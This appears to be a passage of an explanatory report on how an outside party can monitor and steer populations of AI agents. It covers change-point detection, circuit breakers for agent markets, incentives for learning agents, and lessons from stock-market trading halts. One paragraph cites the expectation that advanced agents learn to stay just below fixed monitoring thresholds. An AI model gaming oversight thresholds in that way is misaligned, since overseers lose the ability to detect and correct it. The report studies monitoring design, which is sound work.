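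In general, CUSUM adds up the logarithm of how much more likely each observation is after the change than before it. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) traces the method to Page in 1954 and credits Moustakides with proving in 1986 that it minimises the worst-case delay for a given rate of false alarms. Raising the alarm threshold lengthens the average time to a false alarm at least exponentially, but lengthens the detection delay only roughly in proportion to the threshold. This trade-off suits an outside party that can inspect often.

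Small changes take longer to detect. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that the delay is inversely proportional to a measure of how much the observations differ before and after the change. By that measure, a fall from 60% to 50% takes about four times as many inspections to detect as a fall from 60% to 40%.

These guarantees require the platform to know what normal and abnormal behaviour look like. In their simplest form, they also assume that observations are independent. A language model's past outputs influence later ones, so *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking for changes in how a model behaves given what came before. In practice, detectors can be much slower than the theoretical limit. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) calculates that the start of a false passage in a single model's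 output could in principle be detected after about 1.3 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In a comparison of actual detectors, a trained version of CUSUM needed 11 to 13 tokens, counting only the cases it caught.

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) tested alarms of this kind in simulated populations of up to 500 learning agents. When some agents turned hostile, the median delay before detection was 71 steps, and a quarter of detections took more than 177 steps. After an alarm, the system adjusted the rewards of the agents it held responsible or changed their policies directly. It reduced the share of compromised interactions in 96% of the settings tested, compared with the same kind of learning agents without the system, but the median reduction was only 11.9%. A platform that does not control the agents could adjust their rewards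 but not change their policies directly, so it might achieve less.

### Signs that a tipping point is near

Some indicators are meant to warn before cooperation falls at all. Ecologists and climate scientists look for slower recovery from disturbances, which often occurs as a system approaches a tipping point. The platform's two message formats show why recovery slows. At first, two users of format A earn 2 each, and the tipping point is at one third. If A gradually loses value until they earn only 0.2 each, the tipping point rises to 83%.

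Suppose nearly everyone still uses A, and a few agents switch to B by chance. The share of B then halves in 0.35 units of time when A is worth 2, but in 3.5 units when A is worth 0.2. The platform could notice this slower recovery from larger fluctuations in the share of A, because disturbances would last longer and accumulate. It could also notice that successive readings had become more alike, since the correlation between readings one unit of time apart would rise from 0.14 to 0.82.

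These warning signs fail in several situations:

- A large shock can push the population past the tipping point without any earlier slowdown. If one firm runs 70 of 100 agents and switches them all to B, the other 30 are below the tipping point even when A is worth 2.
- Fluctuations can grow for unrelated reasons. If disturbances double in size because firms update their agents more drastically, the variance quadruples although the population is as stable as before.
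- Estimates need many readings. With 20 readings, the estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.22, so the platform could barely distinguish 0.14 from 0.4. By the time the correlation reaches 0.4, A has lost more than half its value.
- Sampling error adds random variation to every reading, which makes successive readings look less alike and can hide the signal.

This kind of warning does not apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Even where it does apply, slower recovery shows that the population has become fragile but not when it will tip. It is a better reason to take cheap precautions, such as inspecting more often or starting payments at a higher share of A, than to order an immediate halt. Starting payments earlier could matter a great deal, because if the platform still waited until the share of A fell to 45%, the population would already be far below the new tipping point of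 83%.

### Indicators for markets of AI agents

In a real market the outside party may not be able to define cooperation precisely enough to count it. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, propose indicators that do not require such a count. They are concerned with groups of AI agents that together develop abilities none of the members has alone. Their proposal for a controlled agent market includes automatic circuit breakers that respond to signs such as:

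- a rapid increase in how often agents trade with one another
- one group of agents taking control of an unusual share of resources
- a high rate at which agents create new tools.

The response would depend on how serious the breach is. For a mild breach, the market operator would raise transaction fees or limit the number of requests for particular agents or parts of the market. For the most serious breaches, it would pause all non-essential activity. A halt would automatically send the case for analysis, and full operation would resume once someone had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

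Graduated responses make sense when the indicators are unreliable. By the same reasoning that moved the threshold for samples, the operator should act when the probability of a real problem exceeds F/(F + M), where F is the harm from a needless intervention and M is the harm from a miss. If a miss does 100 units of harm and a needless fee does 5, the fee is worth imposing when the probability exceeds about 5%. If a needless full pause does 100, the probability has to exceed 50%. These thresholds assume that both measures would stop the problem, but a fee might not.

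All three indicators can rise for harmless reasons. Trading may speed up before a holiday, and a burst of new tools may follow the release of a better model. A log of transactions also doesn't show which deals were honest. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds may miss a gradual build-up of abilities and may need to be combined with trend monitoring. They also expect advanced agents to learn to stay just below a fixed threshold, which better measurement would not prevent.

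The paper proposes these indicators but does not test them, and it gives no numerical thresholds or false-alarm rates. Tomašev and colleagues say that many of the measures still have to be developed. An operator would first need records of normal activity in such markets, because thresholds and CUSUM are of little use without a baseline.

### What a standing incentive needs to know

A standing reward avoids most of these problems, since it needs no count and can wait for proof of honesty. The next table compares it with two triggered interventions:

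| Intervention | What each agent did | Current state of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Standing reward for cooperators | Needed, but can arrive late | Not needed |
| Reward for cooperators while they are rare | Needed, but can arrive late | Needed in time |
| Halt for everyone when cooperation falls | Not needed | Needed in time |

The halt needs no information about identified agents, so anonymous samples or market totals may be enough. That could make it practical for a regulator without access to individual deals. A triggered reward is the most demanding of the three because it needs information about both identified agents and the population as a whole.

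Mistakes about individual agents weaken a standing reward but do not make it start or stop at the wrong time. With the faulty honesty check described above, the platform pays 95% of honest agents and 30% of dishonest ones. A reward of 2 then raises the average payoff of honest agents relative to dishonest ones by only 1.3, which is still more than the defectors' lead of 1.02. The platform can also save on inspections by checking a random tenth of the agents and paying those that pass ten times as much. The average reward stays the same, but this works only if agents respond to their average earnings and not to individual payments.

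Some uses of the population state tolerate errors well, such as switching from rewards to fines once cooperators are in the majority. A wrong count makes the platform choose the more expensive incentive but leaves the pressure on defectors unchanged, so neither errors nor delay cause cooperation to swing. Near the halfway mark, where mistakes are most likely, the two incentives also cost almost the same. When 60% of agents cooperate, errors from a sample of 100 raise the average cost by less than 1%, and errors from a sample of 25 raise it by about 8%.

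## What happens when agents anticipate the trigger?

When agents can predict how the outside party will react, they take the trigger into account in choosing what to do. A promise they believe can then change their behaviour without the outside party spending anything, and this works best when the desired behaviour is self-sustaining. But agents that profit from an intervention also have a reason to keep the population in the state that triggers it, which is easiest when the desired behaviour is not self-sustaining.

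### Promises that cost nothing

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011; first appeared in 2003) studies an outside party whose only power is to promise payments, which the agents trust it to make. It cannot change the rules, fine anyone or forbid any action.

In their example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent earns 6 alone on the fast one and 4 alone on the slow one. If they share a provider, each earns half as much. The outside party wants them to use different providers, so it promises 10 units to agent 1 if both choose the fast one and 10 units to agent 2 if both choose the slow one.

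| Choices | Agent 1 earns | Agent 2 earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both fast | 3 + 10 | 3 |
| Agent 1 fast, agent 2 slow | 6 | 4 |
| Agent 1 slow, agent 2 fast | 4 | 6 |
| Both slow | 2 | 2 + 10 |

Agent 1 now does better with the fast provider whatever agent 2 does, and agent 2 does better with the slow one whatever agent 1 does. They therefore choose different providers, and neither payment is due. Much smaller promises would also work, as long as agent 1's is above 1 and agent 2's is above 4.

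Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the price of securing an outcome is the sum of the most each agent could gain by departing from it alone. The price is therefore zero exactly when no agent can gain this way, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

The choice between message formats A and B meets this condition. Suppose the platform promises A-users 1.1 units whenever their partner uses B. An A-user then earns 2 with another A-user and 1.1 with a B-user, while a B-user earns 0 with an A-user and 1 with another B-user. Agents that understand the promise therefore all choose A at once, and the platform pays nothing. Pushing a population of imitators past the same tipping point cost about 0.65 units per agent, because imitators respond only to payments that some agent has received.

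In the platform's Prisoner's Dilemma, each of the 100 agents could gain 1 unit by defecting while the others cooperate. Full cooperation therefore requires incentives totaling 100 units a round, and no promise can lower that total.

A promise that is free when agents make no mistakes can still create a liability. If 5% of agents use B by mistake, the platform owes about 0.05 units per agent each round. The platform must also observe every agent's action. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that when agents' preferences are private, it is not possible in general to secure an outcome at zero cost.

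### Steering agents that learn from experience

Many agents will learn from their own results without studying the policy. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023) assumes only that the agents' regret grows slowly. An agent's regret is what it would have earned by using the best single action in every round, minus what it actually earned. Both totals include the outside party's payments and treat the other agents' actions as fixed. If an agent earned 60 over 100 rounds and would have earned 70 by always using format A, its regret is 10.

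A no-regret learner is an agent whose average regret per round falls to zero. With standard algorithms, total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Total regret would be about 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000, so the average would fall from about 0.1 to 0.01.

No total budget fixed in advance can steer all such agents. The proof uses two agents that could settle in either a good or a bad equilibrium. With a budget of B, they play the bad one in every round after the first B², except when the outside party pays enough to break it. The budget can cover at most 2B of these exceptions, so with a budget of 100, the agents spend at most 10,200 rounds away from the bad equilibrium, however long the game continues. Their regret stays within the permitted limit throughout.

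This is consistent with the result that a short push can permanently move imitators past a tipping point, because the impossibility proof covers all low-regret behaviour, including that of agents who return to the old format together once the money runs out.

The outside party can succeed if its total budget grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the target is an equilibrium in which each agent has one action to play. Zhang, Farina and colleagues use a small bonus, α, and pay each agent as follows:

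- α if it plays its target action and so does everyone else
- 1 + α if it plays its target action and somebody else does not
- nothing if it plays any other action.

The extra unit covers anything an agent could lose because others depart from the target. Playing the target action is therefore always better by at least α, so an agent that plays another action in a share s of rounds has average regret of at least αs. As average regret shrinks, s must shrink too. The larger payments then become rare, and a longer game allows a smaller α.

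With two agents and a regret of √T, the theorem limits the average payment per agent to 0.57 over 10,000 rounds and 0.057 over 100 million. The limit on the total payment still rises, from about 5,700 to 5.7 million. With 100 agents, guaranteeing an average payment below 0.1 takes about 26 billion rounds. These are worst-case guarantees, and real agents may settle much sooner, but a platform could hardly rely on the theorem alone.

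The outside party has to know the agents' payoffs and a limit on their regret, and observe every action. In a game with several stages, it may see only what happened, not what agents would have done at points the game never reached. In that case, no fixed cap on individual payments works in every game. The cap has to grow with the length of the game, although the average payment can still fall to zero.

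*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) needs less information than earlier work, because the outside party starts without knowing the agents' payoffs. The outside party keeps adjusting its payments to make an agent's total reward as low as possible, while the agent tries to raise it. On average, the payments end up cancelling the differences between the agent's own payoffs, which reveals those differences. Raising the payment for an action until the agent switches would give a misleading switching point, because a learner's choices also reflect earlier payments.

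Zhang, Chen and colleagues also allow permanent payments where the benefit justifies them, as it might in the Prisoner's Dilemma. However, the number of rounds they need grows as a power of the number of possible action combinations, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 agents with two actions each.

*Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) makes large populations manageable by treating agents as interchangeable. Payments depend on the distribution of behaviour in the population, which the outside party observes along with the record of one randomly chosen agent per round. But the method requires agents to have low regret over every stretch of rounds, not just over the whole game. If the target is not an equilibrium, the outside party must still keep offsetting the agents' incentive to leave it.

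In the most recent extension, *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) answer a question that Zhang, Farina and colleagues left open. They prove that an outside party can find and reach its preferred equilibrium in a multi-stage game without knowing the payoffs, even if it sees only the outcome of each round. Its average payment falls roughly in inverse proportion to the eighth root of the number of rounds, so a tenfold reduction takes about 100 million times as many rounds.

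Language-model agents may not meet the no-regret condition. Jha and colleagues tested models on repeated choices and found that they explored too little. An agent that stops exploring can miss a better action indefinitely.

### When a threshold becomes a ceiling

Suppose the platform wants to keep cooperation from falling below half, so it announces that it will pay each cooperator 2 units, but only while there are 49 or fewer. Cooperating reduces what an agent earns from its deals by 1 unit, and each agent chooses the option that leaves it better off. If at most 48 others cooperate, an agent gains 1 unit overall by joining them and collecting the reward. If 49 others already cooperate, joining them would end the payments, so the agent would lose 1 unit. The number of cooperators therefore settles at 49, and the policy keeps it from rising any higher.

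An operator with many agents can hold the count there on purpose. Suppose one firm runs 40 of the 100 agents, and 30 of the other 60 cooperate. When one of the firm's agents starts cooperating, it loses 1 unit, but the firm's other 39 agents gain a total of 0.79, so the firm loses only 0.21 before any reward.

| Firm's agents that cooperate | All cooperators | Firm's earnings from deals | Firm's rewards | Firm's total |
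|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 24.2 | 0 | 24.2 |
| 19 | 49 | 20.2 | 38 | 58.2 |
| 20 | 50 | 20.0 | 0 | 20.0 |
| 40 | 70 | 15.8 | 0 | 15.8 |

The firm earns most by keeping 21 of its 40 agents dishonest, which protects the 38 units that the other 19 collect. With a standing reward of 2, it would earn most by making all 40 cooperate.

The trigger can even be worse than having no policy. A firm that runs 60 of the 100 agents gains from honesty without any reward, because its own agents receive most of the benefit. If 30 of the other 40 agents cooperate, this firm earns 47.9 when all its agents are honest, which is the most it can earn without rewards. Under the trigger, it earns 78.0 by letting only 19 of its agents be honest, and the total number of cooperators falls from 90 to 49.

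One small agent has little of this power. If it defects to keep the count at 49, it gives up its own chance of a reward, and the 49 agents that cooperate get the benefit. Its choice also rarely matters. If each of the other 99 agents cooperates with a probability of one half, there is about an 8% chance that exactly 49 of them do. With 10,000 agents and a threshold just below half, the chance that one agent's choice matters is 0.8%.

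A temporary subsidy for a message format gives a large firm much less to exploit. Suppose the platform pays each A-user 1.1 units while at most 49 agents use A, and a firm runs 60 agents while the other 40 all use A. To keep the subsidy, the firm has to leave 51 of its agents on B, and it earns about 44 in total. If it moves all 60 to A, it earns 120 without any subsidy.

Even a small operator can sometimes exploit an intervention. When a power line is overloaded, the grid operator may pay some plants to produce less and others to produce more. A plant that expects this can offer power it would not otherwise sell, then accept payment for withdrawing the offer. Hertie School's *Study EU proposal on overloaded power lines would invite gaming* describes a model by Lion Hirth and Ingmar Schlecht in which such bidding worsens congestion and brings plant owners windfall profits.

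In *Congestion Management Games in Electricity Markets* (Ehrhart, Eicke and colleagues, 2026), this strategy remains profitable under strong competition and when plants are unsure where the network will be congested. None of the seven variations tested removed it entirely. A small plant can profit because it is paid for changing its own output, whether or not it caused the congestion. The platform's small agent, by contrast, can collect a reward only by cooperating.

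### Help that arrives only when many fail

A trigger can also encourage agents to take the same risks. *Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) models two banks that each choose which of two industries to lend to. If only one bank fails, the other buys it at a discount. If both fail, the only buyers are outsiders who would run the banks less well, so the regulator may prefer a rescue.

Suppose each bank has a 10% chance of failing. If they lend to different industries, both fail 1% of the time. If they lend to the same industry, both fail 10% of the time. Let the chance to buy a failed rival be worth 3 units to a surviving bank's owners, and let a rescue be worth 5 to the owners of a failed one. In the model, choosing the same industry raises each bank's expected profit by

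0.9 × 0.1 × (5 − 3) = 0.18.

Each bank is as likely to fail as before, but a joint failure is ten times as likely.

Small banks have a stronger incentive than large banks to follow others. A large bank gains from being the only survivor because it can buy a small bank that fails. A small bank cannot afford to buy a large one, but it can hope for a rescue if both fail. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite evidence that regional American banks followed 24 large banks in lending to developing countries before the debt crisis of 1982–84.

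Firms that run AI agents could respond similarly. If a platform covered losses only when many agents failed together, each firm would have a reason to use the same underlying model as its competitors. This would lead to more of the correlated failures that the policy was supposed to soften.

### What the remedies cost

The regulator could discourage the banks from taking the same risks by promising never to rescue them, but the banks may not believe it. Suppose selling a failed bank to outsiders destroys 3 units of value, while a rescue costs the public 1 unit more than a sale. Once both banks have failed, the regulator saves 2 units per bank by breaking its promise. A binding promise to sell both would still be better overall if each bank's chance of failure is below one third, because it would lead the banks to choose different industries. The drawback is that the regulator must sell both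 if they still fail together.

The regulator can also make rescues less attractive. If it takes 40% of each rescued bank, a rescue is worth only 3 units to the owners, and they no longer gain from failing together. This does not work if the owners need to keep more than 60% to have a reason to run the bank well. Committing to rescue only one of two failed banks can also be enough. If each bank is equally likely to be rescued, the prospect of rescue is worth 2.5 units to its owners. However, the regulator has to close a bank it would rather save.

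A promise of emergency lending can be useful even though firms will plan around it. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) warn that AI lets private firms optimise against existing financial rules, but they still recommend that the authorities develop triggered facilities, which start lending automatically when a set condition is met. If firms trust that the lending will start, they have less reason to rush for cash, so the facility may have to lend very little. The same certainty could encourage them to take more risk beforehand.

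**Random or secret thresholds.** Suppose the platform draws a new threshold between 40 and 59 each round, after the firm with 40 agents has chosen how many will cooperate. This makes exploitation less profitable, cutting the firm's expected earnings from 58.2 to 43.7, but it also lowers cooperation. The firm now does best with 14 cooperating agents instead of 19, because each additional one makes it more likely that the payments stop.

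A fixed secret threshold would not stay secret for long. If the other agents keep behaving as before, the firm can find a threshold that lies between 40 and 59 within five rounds by varying its own number of cooperators. Secrecy also rules out the free promises described above, since agents cannot respond to a promise they have not heard.

Research on strategic classification, which studies how people adapt to rules such as credit scores, gives further reasons for openness. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which hiding a rule increases its errors. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) considers agents that respond to an average of past rules because they cannot see the current one. Hiding the rule can then raise the guaranteed limit on mistakes, in some cases tenfold if agents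 give each older rule 90% as much weight as the one that followed it. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) finds that random choices help more when the decision-maker announces them, because agents then respond more predictably. All three papers study rules for judging individuals, so their results may not carry over to a trigger based on a whole population.

**Gradual withdrawal.** The gradual reward that tolerated delays falls from 2 units to zero as cooperation spreads. It also gives a large firm less to exploit, because each additional cooperator lowers it by only 0.02 units. The firm with 40 agents does best with 30 honest ones, which brings the total to 60. It still holds back ten agents, but fewer than under the trigger. Independent agents still settle at about 50 cooperators. To get them to 90, the platform would have to start the reward at 10 units and would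 end up paying 90 units a round.

The platform could base each firm's reward only on what other firms' agents do. If it pays the reward only while at most half of those agents cooperate, the firm with 40 agents can no longer keep its reward by holding some of them back. With 30 of the other 60 cooperating, it does best by making all 40 honest. This requires the platform to know who owns each agent and to stop firms from registering agents under several names. The rule also leaves the ceiling for independent agents almost unchanged.

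**Penalties.** Fining each defector 2 units while there are 49 or fewer cooperators reverses the firm's incentive. If the firm runs 19 honest agents, it pays 42 units in fines. If it runs 20, it pays none, so it brings the total up to 50 cooperators. Independent agents also stop at 50. The platform can set a higher threshold without spending more. If the fine applies at 89 cooperators or fewer, independent agents that believe the threat settle at 90, and nobody pays a fine.

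Threatening to fine defectors has few drawbacks only if the platform has the power to fine and can identify defectors reliably. The platform may fine honest agents by mistake, and firms may leave for a platform with weaker rules. Halting all deals instead doesn't require identifying defectors, but honest agents also lose business, and agents that expect a halt may rush to act before it starts.

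## What do trading halts show about state-triggered intervention?

A short automatic trading halt can interrupt a sudden crash, but a badly designed one can make traders rush to sell. It is hard to establish how often each happens, because exchanges halt trading only after a steep fall, when prices may rebound or keep falling for reasons unrelated to the halt.

Exchanges introduced trading halts after the crash of October 1987 (Charles Schwab, *What Are Stock Market Circuit Breakers?*, 2025). They are probably the longest-running state-triggered intervention in any market that is now largely automated. Halts respond to a price, which is public, exact and available within a fraction of a second, and this gives them a big advantage over the platform with its 100 negotiating agents.

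### How US trading halts work

A market-wide halt, also called a circuit breaker, stops trading in all US shares when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, has fallen far enough below its previous close. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) gives three trigger levels:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Response | Hours in which it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m. |
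| 13% | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m. |
| 20% | The market closes for the day | Any time |

The first two levels can each stop trading only once a day. If the index recovers after the first halt and then drops 7% below the previous close again, trading continues until the fall reaches 13%. This prevents the repeated halts that a single threshold can cause. During a halt, traders can still cancel orders or submit new ones for an auction that sets a single reopening price for each stock.

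The exchanges adopted these rules as a pilot in 2012 (Federal Register, 2020), and the US stock-market regulator, the SEC, made them permanent in 2022 (*Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing*, 2022).

Price bands apply to each stock separately. The Limit Up/Limit Down (LULD) Plan forbids trades too far above or below a stock's average price over the preceding five minutes. For most large-company stocks the limit is 5%, and it doubles in the last 25 minutes of the trading day. With a 5% limit, a stock that averages $40 can't trade below $38 or above $42. Once the lowest offer to sell reaches $38, traders have 15 seconds to accept or withdraw all the offers at that price. If they don't, the exchange that lists the stock pauses trading in it for five minutes and can extend the pause by another five.

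The band follows the recent average price, so it catches sudden moves but misses slow ones. A share that falls steadily by 4% every five minutes never reaches its lower band, yet it loses almost 39% in an hour. The market-wide halt compares the whole index with the previous day's close, so it would catch a gradual fall, but only if the index fell by 7%.

### Five seconds in May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and recovered within about half an hour. That September, staff of the two federal market regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report on this "flash crash". Much of the report concerns the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500.

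At 2:32 p.m. a large fund started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Between 2:41 and 2:45 the price fell by more than 5%. By then outstanding buy orders were worth about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level.

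At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. It does this when stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level, risk triggering one another. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

The timing makes it plausible that the pause helped. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, when prices were already rising, so the end of its selling cannot explain why they began to recover. The five-second pause was too short for people to reconsider much, so any effect probably came from automated orders, with some sellers withdrawing and some buyers returning.

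However, the software pauses trading only when the price has just dropped very fast. Some of these drops would reverse anyway, because a low price attracts buyers. To measure the effect of the pause, we would need to compare similar crashes with and without it, and the events of a single afternoon allow only a rough comparison.

Individual shares had no coordinated pause that day. The New York Stock Exchange switched some of its shares from automated trading to slower auctions, as WatersTechnology's *Industry Seeks Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* describes, but traders could still deal in them on other exchanges. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels, some at one cent. This fits the view that the pause protected the E-mini, but many of these shares and funds normally have far fewer buyers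 than the E-mini, so they might have fared worse anyway.

The market-wide halt in force at the time was not triggered. Its first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and the Dow was down about 9% at its low, at around 2:47 p.m. Even a 10% fall would have had no effect after 2:30 p.m., according to the rules described in the Los Angeles Times' *NYSE Adjusts Circuit Breaker*. The S&P 500 fell by about 8.6% at its worst, so today's rules would have stopped all trading for at least 15 minutes, quite possibly after the E-mini had already begun to recover.

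### Four days in January 2016

China's market-wide halts took effect at the start of 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, moved by 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes. At 7% the market closed for the day. The index fell far enough on the first trading day of the year, and again three days later:

| | Monday 4 January | Thursday 7 January |
|---|---|---|
| 5% down, trading stops | 13:12 | 9:42 |
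| Trading resumes | 13:27 | 9:57 |
| 7% down, market closes | about 13:33 | about 9:59 |

On the Thursday, investors could trade for only about a quarter of an hour. The regulator withdrew the halts that evening.

The last 2% of each day's fall was fast enough to suggest a rush to sell. On the Monday, the first 5% fall took 132 minutes of trading. At that pace, another 2% would have taken about 53 minutes, but it took six minutes. On the Thursday, the last 2% took about two minutes, compared with five at the earlier pace.

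But prices can also move fast after a halt because orders have piled up for 15 minutes. And investors had other reasons to sell. The currency was weakening, economic data were poor, and a six-month ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire.

The evidence from after the withdrawal is no clearer. The index rose by about 2% on the Friday, but the regulator had also announced new limits on sales by large shareholders, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. The index then fell by about 5% on the following Monday and by about 6% on 26 January, with no halts in force. The regulator concluded that the halts had not been the main cause of the earlier fall but had drawn prices towards the trigger. These later falls support the first claim more than the second, since they show that the market could fall steeply without the rule.

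Something similar had happened in the United States on 27 October 1997. The exchanges then halted trading when the Dow fell by 350 points, and again at 550. The first halt began at 2:36 p.m. and lasted half an hour. Trading resumed for 24 minutes before the second trigger closed the market for the day. The Dow had risen so much since the exchanges set these triggers that they amounted to falls of only 4.5% and 7.1%, almost the same as China's later triggers. The next year, the exchanges replaced them with triggers of 10%, 20% and 30%.

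### Why traders may rush towards a halt

*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, 1994) gives a theoretical account of how trading halts can backfire. Traders who fear that they will be unable to trade later move some of their trades earlier. If the price is already near the trigger, these extra orders can push it past the trigger, which is known as the magnet effect.

Suppose several funds want to sell a total of 100 million shares today, and the index is already down 4%. If they sell everything at once, the index will be down 8%. If they sell half, it will be down 6%, then recover to 4% down within an hour as new buyers arrive. Without a halt, the funds do best to sell half now and half later. Even a fund that sees the others rush to sell gains by waiting for the price to recover.

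Now suppose the market closes for the day when the index is down 7%. Waiting is still best for a fund that expects the others to wait. But if the others sell everything now, the market will close after 75 million shares are sold, and a fund that waits is certain to be left holding its shares overnight. It therefore sells at once too. The halt rule has created a second self-sustaining outcome, in which the funds rush to sell and cause the closure they were trying to avoid.

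The rush depends on how much investors stand to lose by being shut out. If the market closes for 15 minutes rather than the whole day, a fund that misses its chance to trade soon gets another. The distance to the next trigger matters for the same reason. In China, investors who resumed trading after the first halt were only two percentage points from a closure for the rest of the day. In the United States, they would be six points from another 15-minute halt.

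Subrahmanyam also considers two markets, only one of which has a halt. As the price nears the trigger, traders move to the market without a halt, and prices there become more volatile. This is a good reason for US exchanges to halt trading at the same time.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, which Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing published in 2024, derives a magnet effect from borrowing. In their model, optimists borrow to buy shares from pessimists, and both adjust their holdings continuously except during a halt. The price could move far enough during a halt to wipe out anyone who had borrowed, so before one begins, optimists sell the shares they bought with borrowed money. The pessimists have to buy these shares, and will do so only at a price they consider low enough.

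If optimists value a share at 100 and pessimists value it at 90, the normal price might be 98 when optimists hold most of the wealth, but it has to fall close to 90 just before a halt. Chen and his co-authors show that simply having a trigger lowers prices, makes them more volatile and makes a halt more likely. The effect is strongest when pessimists hold little of the wealth, because the normal price is then furthest from their valuation.

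This model shows that a magnet effect can arise without irrational traders. But it has no panics, faulty programs or sudden shortages of buyers, so halts in it cannot bring the benefits that exchanges intend, and we cannot use it to judge whether halts do more harm than good.

### Evidence for and against the magnet effect

Laboratory markets come closest to a controlled test. In a 2001 study of circuit breakers, Lucy Ackert, Bryan Church and Narayanan Jayaraman ran nine such markets under three sets of rules: no interruption, a temporary halt, or closure for the rest of the session. People traded earlier when they faced a closure, but the rules did not affect how far prices strayed from the asset's true value. This supports Subrahmanyam's idea that traders bring their trades forward, but not his fear that prices would be worse.

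The evidence from real markets is also mixed. In 2003, David Cho, Jeffrey Russell, George Tiao and Ruey Tsay published a study of the Taiwan Stock Exchange, where a share could then move by at most 7% a day. They found that prices accelerated as they neared the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of the same effect near the lower limit. If fear of being shut out caused the effect, one might expect it to be at least as strong among sellers in a falling market.

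*How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) may be the most informative study for the platform's purposes. It compares price moves in Nasdaq shares that were paused under the rules introduced after May 2010 with similar moves in which no pause occurred. This avoids the main problem with studying a single crash, which is that prices might have turned anyway. The pauses tended to break the price trend and helped prices reflect new information, but afterwards prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. Traders also behaved differently beforehand because they knew that a pause was possible.

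So a pause can correct a price without making trading steadier. That may be good enough for a regulator worried about absurd prices, such as shares trading for a cent, but the same evidence counts against pauses if the aim is steady trading.

Local triggers can also interfere with one another. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Many were exchange-traded funds, whose value depends on the shares they hold. Dealers struggled to work out what a fund was worth when trading in some of its shares was paused or had not yet opened, so they became reluctant to buy it. Fund prices then dropped far below the value of the underlying shares, which led to more pauses. A neighbourhood rule for AI agents could cause the same problem if it stops agents that others rely on for information.

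The current market-wide halts had their first real test in March 2020, when the S&P 500 reached the 7% trigger on four days but never the 13% one. On 16 March it reached the 7% trigger one second after the market opened. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had worked as intended, and it saw little sign of a magnet effect. Its members operate the rule they were assessing, so their conclusions deserve some caution.

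The wider gap between the US triggers explains much of the difference between these four days and China's two. If the United States had closed its market after a 9% fall, two points past its first trigger, it would have closed early on three of the four days. The S&P 500 ended 12 March down about 9.5% and 16 March down about 12%, and on 18 March it was down almost 10% at its lowest point. This suggests that the design of the triggers matters at least as much as the behaviour of traders.

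### A tax that applies all the time

A financial transaction tax is a standing incentive that makes each trade slightly more expensive, in the hope of discouraging short-term speculation that might destabilise prices.

France introduced a 0.2% tax on purchases of shares in French companies worth more than €1 billion on 1 August 2012. *The Impact of the French Securities Transaction Tax on Market Liquidity and Volatility* (Gunther Capelle-Blancard and Olena Havrylchyk, 2016) compares the taxed companies with smaller French companies and with foreign companies on the same exchange, Euronext. News that affected the whole exchange would affect all three groups, so a change in the taxed group alone is probably due to the tax.

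They found that the tax reduced trading volume but had no significant effect on volatility. It also did not change how far a trade of a given size moved the price, a common measure of liquidity. In a 2017 study of the same tax, Jean-Edouard Colliard and Peter Hoffmann estimated that volume fell by about 10% and did find some loss of liquidity.

One reason may be that the tax did not apply to the fastest traders. Buyers were taxed only on shares they still held at the end of the day, so anyone who bought and sold within a day paid nothing. Someone who bought and sold the same amount every week would pay about 10% of that amount a year, while a pension fund that replaced a quarter of its shares each year would pay 0.05% of its holdings. A tax without the same-day exemption would reach high-speed AI traders, but the French experience does not show how they would respond.

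The costs of halts and taxes fall at different times:

| Policy | Calm periods | Severe stress |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | No direct cost | Nobody can trade for at least 15 minutes, and some may sell early |
| Price bands | An occasional needless pause in one share | Many pauses at once, which can make funds hard to value |
| French tax at its original rate | 0.2% of each taxed purchase, and less trading | Still 0.2%, which hardly deters anyone who fears a large loss |

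The four halts of March 2020 took up 60 of the roughly 98,000 minutes in a year of trading, while the tax applies every day. The government can spend much of what investors pay, but the trades that the tax prevents are a real loss.

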